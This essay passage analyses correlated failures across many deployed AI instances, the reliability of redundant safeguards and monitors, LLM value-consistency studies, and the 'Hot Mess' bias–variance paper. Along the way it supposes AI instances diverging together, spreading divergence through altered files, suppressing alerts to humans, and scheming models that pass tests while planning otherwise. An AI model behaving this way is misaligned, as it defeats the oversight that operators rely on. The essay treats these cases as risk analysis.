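Most joint harms would fall short of that extreme. If a plan needs m instances, it becomes possible when the m-th least safe instance is willing to join. Cornes (2007) studies similar intermediate cases under the names "weaker link" and "better shot", with Hirshleifer's two rules at the ends of the range.

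Bostrom and colleagues treat one member's power to block a joint project as the mirror image of the curse. In a Norse myth, the goddess Hel agrees to release the dead god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him, but one giantess refuses, so he stays dead. Such a refusal is desirable if the joint project is harmful.

Much of the disagreement between the averaging and weakest-link views comes from picturing different kinds of harm. Suppose the first publication of a weapon design does harm D and later publications add nothing. The expected harm is then D times the probability of at least one leak, not D times the expected number of leaks. Someone who cares only about expected harm should therefore worry about the worst instance in this case, but ignore it when harm is additive and each loss is small.

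Two disagreements would remain. The first is over the Alignment Research Center's definition, which puts some outcomes off limits however unlikely they are, so no benefit elsewhere can offset them. The second is over whether anyone can estimate the odds. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that nobody can do so for AI risk. Insurers can price car accidents because they have records of many similar events, and a poker player has a precise model of the deck. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore reject expected-value calculations as a guide to AI policy, although they also reject policies built around preventing a single catastrophe.

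### A million instances at one in a million

If a million instances are running and each has a one-in-a-million chance of diverging in a given week, the expected number that diverge that week is one.

Suppose a million instances each have a one-in-a-million chance of diverging in a given week, so the expected number that diverge is one. If they diverge independently, the chance that none do is 0.999999^1,000,000, or about 37%. The chance of at least one is therefore 63%, and the chance of two or more is 26%. If instead a single shared cause makes either all of them diverge or none, the expected number is still one, but all million diverge together in one week out of a million on average, and none diverge in the other weeks.

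| Harm | Independent divergence | One shared cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Additive: expected number of divergent instances | 1 | 1 |
| One instance is enough: chance of disaster | 63% | 1 in a million |
| Ten instances needed: chance of disaster | about 1 in 9 million | 1 in a million |
| A thousand needed: chance of disaster | effectively zero | 1 in a million |

When one failing instance is enough to cause harm, independent failures are about 632,000 times as likely to cause it as a shared cause is. A shared cause is worse when the harm requires many instances to fail. When harm adds up across instances, the expected loss is the same in both cases, but the standard deviation of the number of failures rises from 1 with independent failures to 1,000 with a shared cause. An insurer that could cover ten claims would be able to pay for independent failures almost every week, but a failure from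 the shared cause would bankrupt it.

If the average rate stays fixed, failures that occur together are rarer but larger, because the expected number of divergent instances equals the chance that any diverge multiplied by the average number that diverge when any do. Independent failures give 0.63 × 1.58, and the shared cause gives 0.000001 × 1,000,000, both about 1. In an intermediate case, the instances work in 1,000 separate groups of 1,000, and each group diverges as a whole or not at all. The chance of any divergence in a week is then about 0.1%, and a divergence will usually involve 1,000 instances.

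Influence between instances also changes the average rate of divergence. Suppose each divergent instance leaves messages or altered files that lead 0.9 others, on average, to diverge. One initial failure then produces an expected 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 divergent instances. The chance that at least one instance diverges is still 63%, but the expected number is now ten. If each divergent instance leads more than one other to diverge, on average, a single lapse can spread through much of the population. A first failure is then as likely as it is among independent instances, but the resulting divergence can be as large in scale as one with a shared cause. A developer who tests instances only in isolation will miss this risk.

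"One in a million" also means different things in the two cases. For independent lapses, it is a frequency that researchers can measure by taking more samples. If the shared cause is a flaw that is either in the weights or not, it is a measure of uncertainty about a single fact. Narayanan and Kapoor make this distinction with the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Without intervention, the real odds were either 0% or 100%, and further measurements settled which. They regard catastrophic misalignment as the same kind of risk, which research might show to be zero. But if a flaw appears only under a trigger that nobody has yet supplied, a year without incident across a million instances would be little evidence that the flaw is absent.

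### Why separate copies fail together

Software engineers met this problem in N-version programming, a method from 1978 in which several teams independently write a program to the same specification. The system runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. If each version fails on one input in 1,000 and the failures are independent, a given pair will both fail on only one input in a million.

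In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether programs written separately fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Knight and Leveson told them not to discuss the project, then ran each version on a million random test cases and compared its outputs with those of a well-tested reference program. Six versions never failed, and the rest each succeeded on more than 99% of the cases.

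Two or more of the 27 versions failed on the same case 1,255 times. If failures were independent, we would expect about 127 such cases, given the individual failure rates. Three or more versions failed together on 704 cases, when we would expect fewer than one, and eight versions failed together on two cases.

The students had not copied each other. Versions from different universities failed on the same inputs, and the errors came from similar misunderstandings. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was the same as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not with limited precision. More than one forgot that three points lie on a line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. About half of the faults affected two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone.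 Testing may also remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones.

Proponents of the method attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The original paper acknowledges that it covers one small application, written mostly by programmers with little professional experience. It concludes only that N-version systems may be less reliable than the theory predicts, which leaves open whether they are still worth building. Redundancy works well in hardware, where parts wear out independently, but *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* warns that it doesn't automatically work for design mistakes.

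Instances of a language model have much more in common than those 27 programs, because they share every weight. How much this matters depends on how the bad behaviour is spread over prompts. If r(x) is the per-prompt rate and two instances receive the same prompt, the chance that both misbehave is

$$E[r(x)^2] = (E[r(x)])^2 + \operatorname{Var}(r(x))$$

If instances failed independently, the chance of two failing on the same prompt would be the square of the average failure rate. Variance in the failure rate between prompts adds to that chance. Model A misbehaves in 1% of samples on every prompt, so it has no such variance, and two instances both fail on one prompt in 10,000. Model B always misbehaves on one prompt in 100 and never on the others, so two instances both fail on one prompt in 100. A majority vote among three instances cuts A's failure rate from 1% to about 0.03% but leaves B's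 at 1%.

If every instance of model B receives its own randomly chosen prompt, the instances fail independently. Their failures become correlated when something makes the prompts alike, such as a major news story or a business that starts every conversation with the same instruction. The correlation therefore depends on the deployment as well as the weights. Narayanan and Kapoor note that when many applications rely on one model, an attacker can exploit the same weakness in all of them, as worms did with Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

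According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people are again experimenting with many programs written to the same specification, because language models have made programs so cheap to produce. Voting among programs written by one model may improve reliability less than voting among the 1986 students' programs did, since those had different authors.

Testing can't establish that instances fail independently when failures are very rare. Butler and Finelli of NASA made this argument about separately written programs in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. If two instances each fail once in a million trials, and their failures are independent, they should fail together about once in a trillion trials. Tests might reveal a strong correlation much sooner, but confirming that none exists would take trillions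 of trials.

### Barriers, detection and reversibility

Suppose a safeguard outside the model blocks each harmful attempt independently with 99% probability. If one instance is enough to cause a disaster and instances diverge independently, the safeguard cuts the weekly risk from 63% to about 1%. If a shared cause leads a million instances to make the attempt, about 10,000 get through, so the chance of disaster remains one in a million. For a plan that needs 1,000 successful instances, a safeguard that let through one attempt in 10,000 would normally be enough, because only about 100 of the million attempts would succeed.

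Three safeguards that each let through 1% of attempts would together let through one in a million, but only if their failures are independent. Knight and Leveson's result is a reason to doubt that similar safeguards fail independently, and a second instance of the same model is an especially poor check on the first if the two share a blind spot. This strengthens Narayanan and Kapoor's case for putting the main defences outside the model. A model asked for a persuasive email often can't tell whether the purpose is marketing or fraud. An email filter, a browser that blocks malicious sites and a trained employee catch fraud in different ways, so they are less likely to miss the same attack.

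Narayanan and Kapoor call this broader approach resilience, meaning a system's capacity to deal with harm. In a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they argue that restricting access to powerful AI relies on a single chokepoint, whereas resilience spreads defences across society. A hospital that can keep working after its records system fails, for example, faces a repair bill instead of a possible disaster. When resilience limits the harm from any one failure, the average across instances becomes a better guide to the total harm.

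They also expect organisations to trust AI with consequential decisions only after it has performed reliably in less critical ones. That would expose a model that often misbehaves, but not one that rarely does. A model could complete 10,000 randomly chosen tasks without failing and still have a failure rate of 3 in 10,000, or 300 divergent instances in a million.

Their later essay acknowledges that many defences aren't yet in place, and names schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies among the systems at real risk. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* raises a deeper objection. It predicts that AI will begin improving itself within two to ten years and become capable enough to overturn their assumptions about what AI can't do. If so, a barrier that blocks 99% of attempts today may block far fewer later. Neither side can settle the disagreement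 from present failure rates.

Detection works best in different cases from barriers. A monitor that spots 1% of divergent instances will usually miss a single lapse, but if a million instances all diverge together, it will flag about 10,000, too many to overlook. The operator can then stop every instance or change the weights they all share. This helps only if the operator can respond before the harm is done. If an instance can publish a file in a second and the operator needs an hour to stop the instances, detection will come too late to prevent it.

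A plan that needs many instances gives people more chances to notice it. Suppose a plan needs 100 instances, and each independently has a 5% chance of alerting a human when it learns of the plan. The chance that none do is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If a shared flaw also keeps the instances from alerting anyone, that protection disappears.

Which view fits depends mostly on whether the action can be reversed. Bostrom and colleagues find the curse worse for irreversible actions, though even with reversible ones people waste resources undoing mistakes and may notice the harm too late. Anthropic similarly writes that humanity doesn't have to get everything about the transition to advanced AI right but does need to avoid irrecoverable mistakes. If an agent deletes a database that has no backup, that one deletion may ruin the business. If there is a good backup, the business only has to restore the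 data, and a hundred such deletions take about a hundred times as much work to undo.

Small, reversible decisions can add up to an irreversible outcome. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny steps over thousands of days. Things could still go badly wrong there if people couldn't understand what each step was doing. Many instances acting at once can cause the same problem much faster. A support team that can restore 50 databases a day can easily handle one deletion, but if a shared flaw leads a million instances to delete one each, restoring them all will take nearly 55 years.

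## What models say when asked the same value question repeatedly

Researchers have tested how much a model's stated values vary by giving it the same moral question or questionnaire many times, in a new conversation each time. Most of the models tested give largely the same answers. Their answers change more often when researchers retell a scenario from another point of view, swap the order of the options or ask for a verdict in a different way.

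### Repeating an identical prompt

Estimates of how much a model's answers vary between runs differ widely. *The Ethics Engine* (2025), which describes a software tool for giving psychological questionnaires to models, reports that ten runs of the same questionnaire gave nearly identical results at both temperatures tested, 0 and 1. Standard deviations were often below 0.1 on a 7-point scale, and the paper concludes that extensive repeated sampling isn't necessary to establish a pattern. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) reports much more variation. It gave several questionnaires to 50 models, and three of the items appeared twice with identical prompts. The two answers matched exactly in 70.5% of 139 pairs.

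Both results can be right if the first describes averages over a whole questionnaire. If the answers to 30 items vary independently, each with a standard deviation of half a point, their average has a standard deviation of only 0.5/√30, or about 0.09. The second paper shows the same contrast, with a correlation of 0.55 between single repeated answers but 0.915 between the two sets of model averages, each taken over 35 repeated items. A few runs may therefore be enough to draw up a model's overall profile, but they are a much weaker guide to the answer one user will get to one question.

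Repeatability also depends on the model. In *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), 31 models answered a survey 20 times in the role of each of 30 people, with a new sampling seed for each call. The intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variance in answers that comes from differences between the 30 characters rather than between repeats, ranged from 0.52 for DeepSeek 3.2 to 0.93 for GPT-5.4 and three others, with a median of 0.87. The smaller versions of GPT-5.4 scored only 0.67 and 0.56, so results for a company's best model may not be a good guide to its cheaper ones. These models were imitating other people, though, and a model could play a role very consistently even if its own stated values varied.

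Zhang and colleagues found far more disagreement on their emoji task. They gave GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 each query five times at temperature 0.2, and more than half of the queries received at least two different answers. The same models were highly consistent on mathematics problems. The result is about questions without a clear answer in general, and it applies to moral questions only by analogy.

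The low temperature makes that much disagreement surprising. When the answer is a single token, a temperature of 0.2 raises the ratio between two answers' probabilities to the fifth power. Answers that split 70–30 at temperature 1 will split about 99–1 at 0.2, and five runs will all agree 93% of the time, compared with 17% at temperature 1. Disagreement within five runs at 0.2 therefore usually means that the leading answers had nearly equal probabilities at temperature 1.

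A handful of identical answers is weak evidence about how often a model gives rare ones. If a model gives the same answer five times, the usual 95% upper bound on how often it would answer differently is 45%. After twenty identical answers, the bound is 14%. A study with thousands of questions could still estimate how often unusual answers occur on average, but researchers mostly summarise each question by its mean or most common answer, which discards the unusual ones. Fixed answer options also exclude any reply that nobody anticipated.

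The timing of repeated tests also affects what they can detect. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) advises repeating a test even at temperature 0, and lists unannounced model updates among the things repeats can detect. Repeats taken within an hour would miss an update. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) allows for this by resending identical moral prompts after gaps of three days to four weeks, which gives a baseline for judging the effects of answer order and wording.

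### Ranking values in long answers

Nair and Wang studied answers several paragraphs long, the kind people usually get when they ask for advice. They tested five small open models (Llama 3, Gemma 2, Mistral, Qwen 2 and OLMo, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters) before and after alignment training, which turns a model that continues text into an assistant whose answers people prefer.

The questions came from two sets. One has 1,360 everyday dilemmas, such as whether a woman should make her health status public. The other has 63 public-opinion survey questions, such as how important it is for gun owners to tell visitors with children about guns in the house. The prompt asked for exactly 5, 10 or 20 arguments in order of importance. GPT-4o then split each answer into arguments and matched each argument to values from a list of 301. A value's score was its average position across answers. If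 honesty first appears in the second of ten arguments in one answer and the fourth of ten in another, its score is 0.3.

The rankings from the ten long answers, sampled at temperature 0.9, agreed more after alignment training than before it. The agreement was statistically significant for most models, but OLMo's rankings had little in common from one sample to the next. Agreement was also higher on the everyday dilemmas than on the opinion questions. Nair and Wang take this as a sign that models' values are more stable in everyday moral situations than on subjects like crime, technology and politics.

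That last difference may be partly due to the number of questions. Each ranking pools the answers to a whole set, and an average over 63 questions has about 4.6 times as much random error as an average over 1,360. Rankings from the opinion questions would therefore agree less even if the models were equally inconsistent on every question. Pooling also hides reversals on single questions, so a model could give the opposite answer about Emma on every other run and its overall ranking of 301 values would barely change.

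The length of the answer also affected the ranking. For short answers, Nair and Wang had the models choose between two actions in the everyday dilemmas, and scored the values on each side with TrueSkill, an algorithm for rating players in online team games. A value gains points when its side is chosen, as a player does when their team wins. These rankings correlated only weakly with the rankings from long answers. Some of the mismatch could come from the scoring, since choosing an action and ordering arguments are different tasks. But the long answers were all scored the same way, and the rankings from 10 and 20 arguments still agreed more with each other than with the rankings from 5. Alignment training made the rankings only modestly more consistent across lengths, and did not do so reliably on the opinion questions.

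### Sampling compared with wording, order and context

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, measured how sampling and wording affect models' judgments of the same dilemmas. They collected 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models, all now superseded (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B), decided at temperature 0.4 whether the fault lay with the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one. Each model judged every original post three times. A fifth model then rewrote the posts in 11 ways, and the four models judged the new versions. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewrites and found that all preserved the core conflict.

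| What changed | How often verdicts differed |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing (three runs on the same post) | 4–13%, depending on the model |
| One sentence or trivial detail | 7.5% |
| The point of view of the telling | 24.3% |
| The way the prompt asked for a structured verdict | 32.4% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that sampling noise largely accounts for the effect of trivial edits, but their comparison probably understates that effect a little. The first row appears to count a post whenever its three runs didn't all match, while the second counts a rewritten post when a single new run differed from the majority of the original three. With two possible verdicts, a single new run on an unchanged post would differ from that majority only one-third to two-thirds as often as three runs fail to match. That puts the noise at roughly 1% to 9%, so trivial edits may have a small effect of their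 own. Sampling noise can't explain the effect of retelling the story from another point of view.

The last row comes from a separate sample of 1,200 posts and rewrites, divided equally among four kinds of verdict, so rare verdicts count for more than in ordinary use. When the models could also reply in free-form advice, only 35.7% of cases got the same verdict under all three ways of asking. Some of that disagreement arose when another model sorted the advice into verdicts. Two people who did this sorting agreed on the exact category only 66.1% of the time, though they agreed on whether the advice blamed the narrator 88.7% of the time.

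When a model gave inconsistent verdicts on a post it was asked about repeatedly, rewriting the post was also more likely to change its verdict, with correlations between 0.37 and 0.71 depending on the model. Near-ties would produce this pattern, because an edit that takes 10 percentage points from a verdict will overturn the majority if the verdict started at 55% but not if it started at 95%. Repeated sampling is therefore an easy way to find many of the questions on which wording matters. It won't find all of them, since in 37.9% of the dilemmas the verdict survived the trivial edits but changed when the point of view did.

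Some additions to a post pushed the verdicts in a predictable direction. The models blamed the narrator more when the post mentioned that most people thought the narrator had overreacted. Adding "I don't think I did anything wrong here" often increased the blame too. Taking more samples does not remove these effects, because they shift the whole distribution of verdicts.

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) avoided sampling noise by using the probabilities a model gave to its first token instead of sampling answers. They asked GPT-5.2, Llama 4 and versions of Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok which of two wrongs was worse. Each story described a violation of one of seven principles, including physical care, loyalty, fairness and sanctity. The stories came in six blocks, from more to less severe, and each pair appeared in both orders, which made 12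 sets of choices per model and 60 in all.

A model's choices can reflect a ranking of the seven principles only if they are transitive. For example, a model that judges cruelty worse than disloyalty, and disloyalty worse than sacrilege, must also judge cruelty worse than sacrilege. The majority choices were transitive in 36 of the 60 sets. Seven principles form 21 pairs, and if a coin toss decided each pair, the choices would be transitive about once in 416 tries, so the models' choices clearly had some structure. But the preferences were mostly weak. When Wasson and colleagues required a probability of at least 90% for every choice, only 8 sets passed, 6 of them from GPT-5.2.

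Reversing the order of the options changed the result in 26 of 30 comparisons. That count includes cases where two neighbouring principles swapped places, so it overstates how inconsistent the models were. But some changes were drastic. In one of Grok's sets, reversing the order moved violations of physical care from the worst of the seven to the second least bad.

Averaging the results would hide this variation. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's probabilities over its 12 sets, four of the five models had a transitive ranking, with violations of physical care as the worst and disloyalty as the least bad. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from the individual sets. Opposite order effects cancel in an average, but a user puts the options in only one order and gets the answer for that order.

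The models in this experiment answered without first reasoning about the question, and reasoning might have made them steadier. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva examined three models that reason before answering and describe the gain in stability as limited. Zhang and colleagues placed each of 242 survey questions in 625 invented situations, which varied in economic pressure, social norms, risk and hierarchy. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made the models' expressed values about 12% less sensitive to the situation overall but 13% more sensitive to risk. Some of that sensitivity may be good judgment, since people also weigh security more heavily when they are in danger.

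In these experiments, changing how someone tells the story or asks for the verdict generally affects a model's answer more than random sampling does, while a trivial edit affects it about as much as sampling. Repeating one prompt measures only the variation from sampling.

### From answers to acts

All of these studies record a model's answers about situations described to it. A model might answer in all of a thousand runs that an accountant should report a fraud, and still leave out a fraud it comes across when summarizing a client's files. The two prompts have little in common, and nothing about how models work guarantees that the answer to one will predict the response to the other.

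Models' general statements about their values do not always match their judgments in particular cases. Wasson and colleagues cite earlier work in which models' self-reported values failed to predict their later judgments. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) notes that few studies check both whether a test gives repeatable scores and whether it measures what it is meant to measure, and it compares questionnaire scores with what models do in realistic tasks. Without such a comparison, high repeatability shows only that a model answers a questionnaire the same way each time.

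### Models trained from different seeds

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how much models differ when only the training seed changes. They used Pythia, a family of open models built for research, in five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with five training seeds for each size. At many points during training, they gave models that differed only in their seed the same 4,662 pieces of text and compared the probabilities for the next token using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

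$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_s p(s) \log \frac{p(s)}{q(s)}$$

Here p(s) and q(s) are the probabilities that the two models give to token s. The divergence is zero if the models agree exactly and grows as they move apart. Training went through four phases:

- Until about step 16, every model gave all tokens nearly equal probability, and the differences between seeds hardly changed.
- From step 16 to step 256, the models learned how common each token is, whatever the context, and became much more alike.
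- From step 256 to about step 2,000, they began to use context, each in its own way, and moved sharply apart.
- After step 2,000, they slowly became more alike again.

In the last phase, seeds of larger models converged faster, while those of the smallest models hardly converged and finished about as far apart as they had started. All the models kept getting better at predicting text, even while they were moving apart, so similar overall performance doesn't prove similar behaviour. The seeds agreed most on common words and on function words such as "the" and "of". They agreed less on nouns and verbs, which carry most of the content of advice, and on rare words they ended up further apart than before training began.

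It is unclear how far this applies to the values of a deployed model. The largest model in the study is tiny by current standards, and the trend with size suggests, but doesn't prove, that large models differ less between seeds. The divergence is also a poor guide to rare behaviour, because it can be no larger for a tenfold difference in dangerous advice than for a difference in style. For example, it is about 0.035 if one model would tell a user to sign an unread safety report 0.5% of the time and another 5% of the time, and also about 0.035 if one model uses a harmless word 50% of the time and the other 63%.

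Most training for values happens later, when developers fine-tune a model that has already learned to predict text. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) shows that the seed matters at this stage too. Changing it produced significant variation in both overall scores and individual answers on standard tests of language understanding. Two models with the same score can therefore fail on different questions.

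There is little direct evidence about values. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), a study of cognitive biases in models, repeats the fine-tuning with three seeds and notes that such comparisons are rare because fine-tuning large models is expensive. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), which studies fine-tuning that makes models misbehave, also uses three random seeds and reports the mean. A mean misbehaviour rate of 10% could come from three models at 10% each or from one at 30% and two at zero, a difference that would matter to a developer about to release one of them.

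This variation occurs between training runs of the same recipe. Users of a released model never see it, because all the instances share the weights from one seed. If that seed produced the model with the 30% rate, resampling won't produce one of the better models. Repeated samples can show that the released model's rate is 30%, but only a second training run with a different seed could show whether the recipe or the seed was responsible.

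### Whether answers should vary

On contested questions, some variation in a model's answers may be desirable. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) calls a model distributionally pluralistic if its answers to a question vary in the same proportions as those of a chosen population. Suppose 60% of a town's residents would report a neighbour's illegal building work and 40% wouldn't. A distributionally pluralistic model would advise reporting it in 60% of samples, while a model that always gave the majority view would advise reporting it every time. Wasson and colleagues cite a related argument by Haas and others that a model with many users should accommodate several sets of moral commitments in parallel.

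But each user sees only one sampled answer. Someone who asks about the neighbour is told either to report the work or to leave it alone, with no sign that the model often gives the opposite advice. Only someone who reads many samples, such as a researcher using a model to simulate a survey, can see the 60–40 split. Sorensen and colleagues also propose Overton pluralism, in which a single answer sets out the range of reasonable views. This seems better for people who want advice, and such answers could be the same for every user without favouring the majority.

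A model whose answers match the spread of views in a population will also reproduce that population's worst views. If one adult in 200 would sign a safety report without reading it, the model would recommend doing so in one sample out of 200. Somebody has to decide which questions are open to reasonable disagreement, and no survey can settle that. Wasson and colleagues accept that the right target depends on the setting, and suggest that where a protocol governs high-stakes decisions, a single ordering of principles, applied every time, may be better than a mixture.

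The spread in current models' answers doesn't look much like human disagreement. Zhang and colleagues compared models with about 95,000 respondents to the World Values Survey, an international poll. Of 21 representative models, 11 had less variety in their answers across all 625 situations than the people of the most uniform country in the survey. Even the models with more variety usually differed from people in their average values, and such differences accounted for about 92% of the measured distance between models and countries. The mapping from survey questions to values is open to doubt because five language models did the labelling. All five linked the importance of friends to stimulation and conformity, though the theory behind the study has a separate value, benevolence, for concern with people close to oneself.

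Wasson and colleagues tested more directly whether a model's varied choices could come from a population of people who each rank the principles consistently. Suppose 90% of a population thinks cruelty is worse than disloyalty, and 90% thinks disloyalty is worse than sacrilege. At most 20% can reject one or the other, so at least 80% must think cruelty is worse than sacrilege. If a model matched both 90% figures but chose cruelty over sacrilege only 60% of the time, its majority ranking would still be transitive, but no mixture of consistent people could produce its answers. Only 13 of the 60 sets passed this test. In the other 47, the model's answers did not vary the way answers from people with different but coherent principles would. After averaging, four of the five models passed, but this is weaker evidence of consistency than it seems, because averaging opposed preferences pulls the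 probabilities towards 50%, where the test is easy to pass.

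## Whether model failures are consistent or random

A model that gives bad advice may give the same bad advice in every sample, or it may go wrong in a different way each time. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a model's error is consistent and how much is random. They found that errors become less consistent the longer a model reasons or acts, and they infer that advanced AI is more likely to cause accidents than to consistently pursue a wrong goal. However, a rare failure can count as random on their measure even when it is deliberate.

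### Splitting error into bias and variance

Statisticians split average squared error into two parts. Bias is the gap between the average output and the correct one, and variance is the spread of the outputs around their average:

$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}$$

A bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms heavy has bias. One whose readings jump around the true weight has variance.

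Researchers usually estimate these quantities by retraining a model several times and comparing the results. Hägele and colleagues instead keep one trained model and compare its repeated attempts at the same task. They define error-incoherence as the share of total error that comes from variance, summed over all the questions i in a set:

$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum_i \text{Variance}_i}{\sum_i \text{Error}_i}$$

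Error-incoherence is the share of a model's total error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model makes exactly the same errors every time. Because it is a share, it can rise while the model improves. If squared bias falls from 0.10 to 0.02 and variance from 0.10 to 0.04, total error drops from 0.20 to 0.06, but error-incoherence rises from 50% to 67%.

For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues mainly use a version based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

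$$E[\mathrm{KL}(y \,\|\, f)] = \mathrm{KL}(y \,\|\, \bar f) + E[\mathrm{KL}(\bar f \,\|\, f)]$$

Here y puts all the probability on the correct option, f is the model's answer in one sample, and f̄ is a geometric average of its answers. The first term on the right corresponds to squared bias and the second is the variance. In the main experiments, the leading commercial models gave a probability for every option instead of choosing one. A model can then give two options 50% each in every sample, which counts as consistent. The patterns were similar with squared error.

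### Longer reasoning and less consistent errors

The experiments used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family, all now superseded. The models answered graduate-level science questions and general knowledge questions, fixed bugs in real software, and answered safety questions about topics such as being shut down or retrained. Each question got at least 30 samples. For the science and knowledge questions, these were three samples from each of ten prompts with different worked examples, so some of the variance there comes from the prompts rather than from random sampling.

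Hägele and colleagues sorted questions by how long the models reasoned about them and found that error-incoherence rose with reasoning length for every type of task. In the software tasks, it also rose with the number of actions. They present most of these results as charts and give few numbers. In one transcript, Sonnet 4 switches between two options in almost every sample when asked about being disconnected, but they chose this example because its variance was among the highest.

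Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty might explain the trend. To check, Hägele and colleagues split the samples for each question at the median reasoning length. The longer half had much higher error-incoherence, although accuracy was about the same in both halves. Splitting the software runs by number of actions gave the same result. Telling a model to reason for longer slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4.

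The split accounts for differences in difficulty between questions, but it doesn't show that long reasoning makes a model inconsistent. A model may reason longer in the samples where it is undecided. Some wrong options may also need a longer argument to look plausible, so long samples would reach a wider range of answers whichever model produced them. In the software tasks, a run that reached 250 messages or one hour was counted as having repaired nothing, so some of the inconsistency on long tasks may come from runs that hit these limits.

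### Larger models

Hägele and colleagues gave the knowledge questions to Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, again grouping the questions by reasoning length. Larger models were more accurate in every group, and their errors were more consistent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. Bias fell with size at a similar rate in all the groups, while variance fell much more slowly on the hard questions. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, but error-incoherence did not rise on the hardest group for Meta's Llama 3 models.

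A second experiment tested whether a model learns the right objective before it learns to pursue it reliably. Hägele and colleagues wrote a simple optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function:

$$f(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}(x-b)^{\top} A\,(x-b)$$

The position x has four coordinates, b is the lowest point, and A sets the shape of the bowl, which was up to 50 times as steep in some directions as in others. Hägele and colleagues recorded 20,000 of the program's paths and trained small language models, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to predict each step from the current position. Each model then took 2,048 steps by itself from each of 4,096 starting points. As model size increased, the bias of the final positions fell much faster than their variance. The researchers conclude that the models learned the correct objective sooner than they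 learned to carry out a long sequence of steps.

In this experiment the models always chose the most likely token, so the variation came from the different starting points. The results are therefore evidence about consistency between situations, not between repeated samples from one prompt. The models also trained on only one objective, so they had little opportunity to learn a wrong one. A small model that missed the lowest point probably did so because it couldn't follow the path, not because it was aiming at something else.

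The paper's third piece of evidence on size is a survey of 15 people. Four of them listed 60 AI models, animals, people and organisations. Some of the others ranked the list by intelligence and the rest by coherence, meaning roughly how well a single set of goals explained each one's behaviour. The entities ranked as more intelligent were ranked as less coherent. The survey records impressions, and an organisation with many conflicting goals could still make the same errors every time.

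### Accidents or wrong goals

In a blog post about the paper, Hägele and colleagues imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down. They say their results are evidence that future failures may look more like industrial accidents of this kind than like a model steadily pursuing a goal nobody trained it to have. If the training objective itself is wrong, though, a more capable model will pursue it more consistently, so they think research on specifying goals correctly becomes relatively more important.

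*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, accepts that models' errors become more incoherent as tasks get longer but rejects most of the conclusions that the paper and its publicity draw. It objects that larger models were at least as consistent as smaller ones in most of the experiments. Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, replied that two of its three main comparisons, the survey and the toy optimiser, show a clear rise in incoherence with intelligence. Among language models answering actual questions, the relationship is mixed, and the revised blog post calls it inconsistent.

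The post also questions whether a high incoherence score is reassuring. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 is almost entirely "incoherent", but it could be extremely capable. Sohl-Dickstein answered that such a model would still be preferable, because any bad behaviour would be less likely to be consistent across instances or over time. That is an advantage when harm requires many instances to act together, but it offers little protection when one instance is enough.

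They also disagree about a model that behaves well in tests while planning to act differently later. Sohl-Dickstein said such a scheming model would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome its developers didn't want. But a test can only measure that outcome if it happens during the test, and a scheming model that passes every question produces no errors to divide into bias and variance.

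Some readers of the post discussed whether capable systems would fail at random. One argued that a competent system with a wrong goal would normally pick the best available action each time, so inconsistent failures are some evidence against such a goal. Another pointed out that randomising is often the best strategy, as it is in games where an opponent can exploit a predictable player. A third thought the main finding was obvious, since harder tasks produce more mistakes and nothing suggests that they produce more consistent misalignment. The third argument depends on mistakes being random, but a model that misunderstands a concept can make the same mistake in every sample.

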